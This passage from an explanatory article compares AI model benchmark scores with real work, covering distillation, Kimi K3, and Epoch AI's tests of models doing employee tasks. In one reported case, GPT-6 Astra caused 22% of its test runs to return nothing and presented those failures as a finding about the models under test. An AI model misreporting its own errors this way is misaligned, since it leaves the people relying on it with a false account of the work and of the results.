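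The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a training set collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming and office work but little hacking. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such safeguards off, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

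This is a conjecture, and other facts suggest it isn't the main cause. Filters against hacking don't explain why Kimi K3 ranked 18th in medical coding or 33rd in mortgage tax. Moonshot also had little time to copy Fable 5, which came out about five weeks before Kimi K3, although it could have used earlier Claude models. GLM-5.3's cyber score also shows that an open-weight developer can train this skill well, whether or not closed models will produce examples of it to copy.

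Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but is "not a panacea", and that it matters less as more of a model's training consists of graded practice on tasks. A skill learned by distillation is real if it carries over to new questions of the same kind, so distillation itself doesn't inflate scores.

### Closed models with equal scores and unequal work

Public scores can also mislead in comparisons between closed models. Lambert cites Google's Gemini 3, which had "incredible benchmarks" but hardly mattered in the market for agents. Epoch AI has since measured such a mismatch directly by giving models its own employees' work.

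In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked AI models' work against the standards they would apply to a colleague. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of its test runs returned nothing, and it presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

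By November the leaders' scores had diverged. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If GPT-6.2 Astra were open-weight, many readers would have taken this gap as proof that its public scores were inflated. They may be partly inflated anyway, or Fable may be better at the particular work Epoch AI does. The October round also had only 11 tasks, so doing much better on two of them would be enough to produce this gap.

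The same test also provides some evidence against the subject explanation. In October, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, the kind of work open-weight developers train for most. Mantell and Stewart write that the open-weight models struggled even on those.
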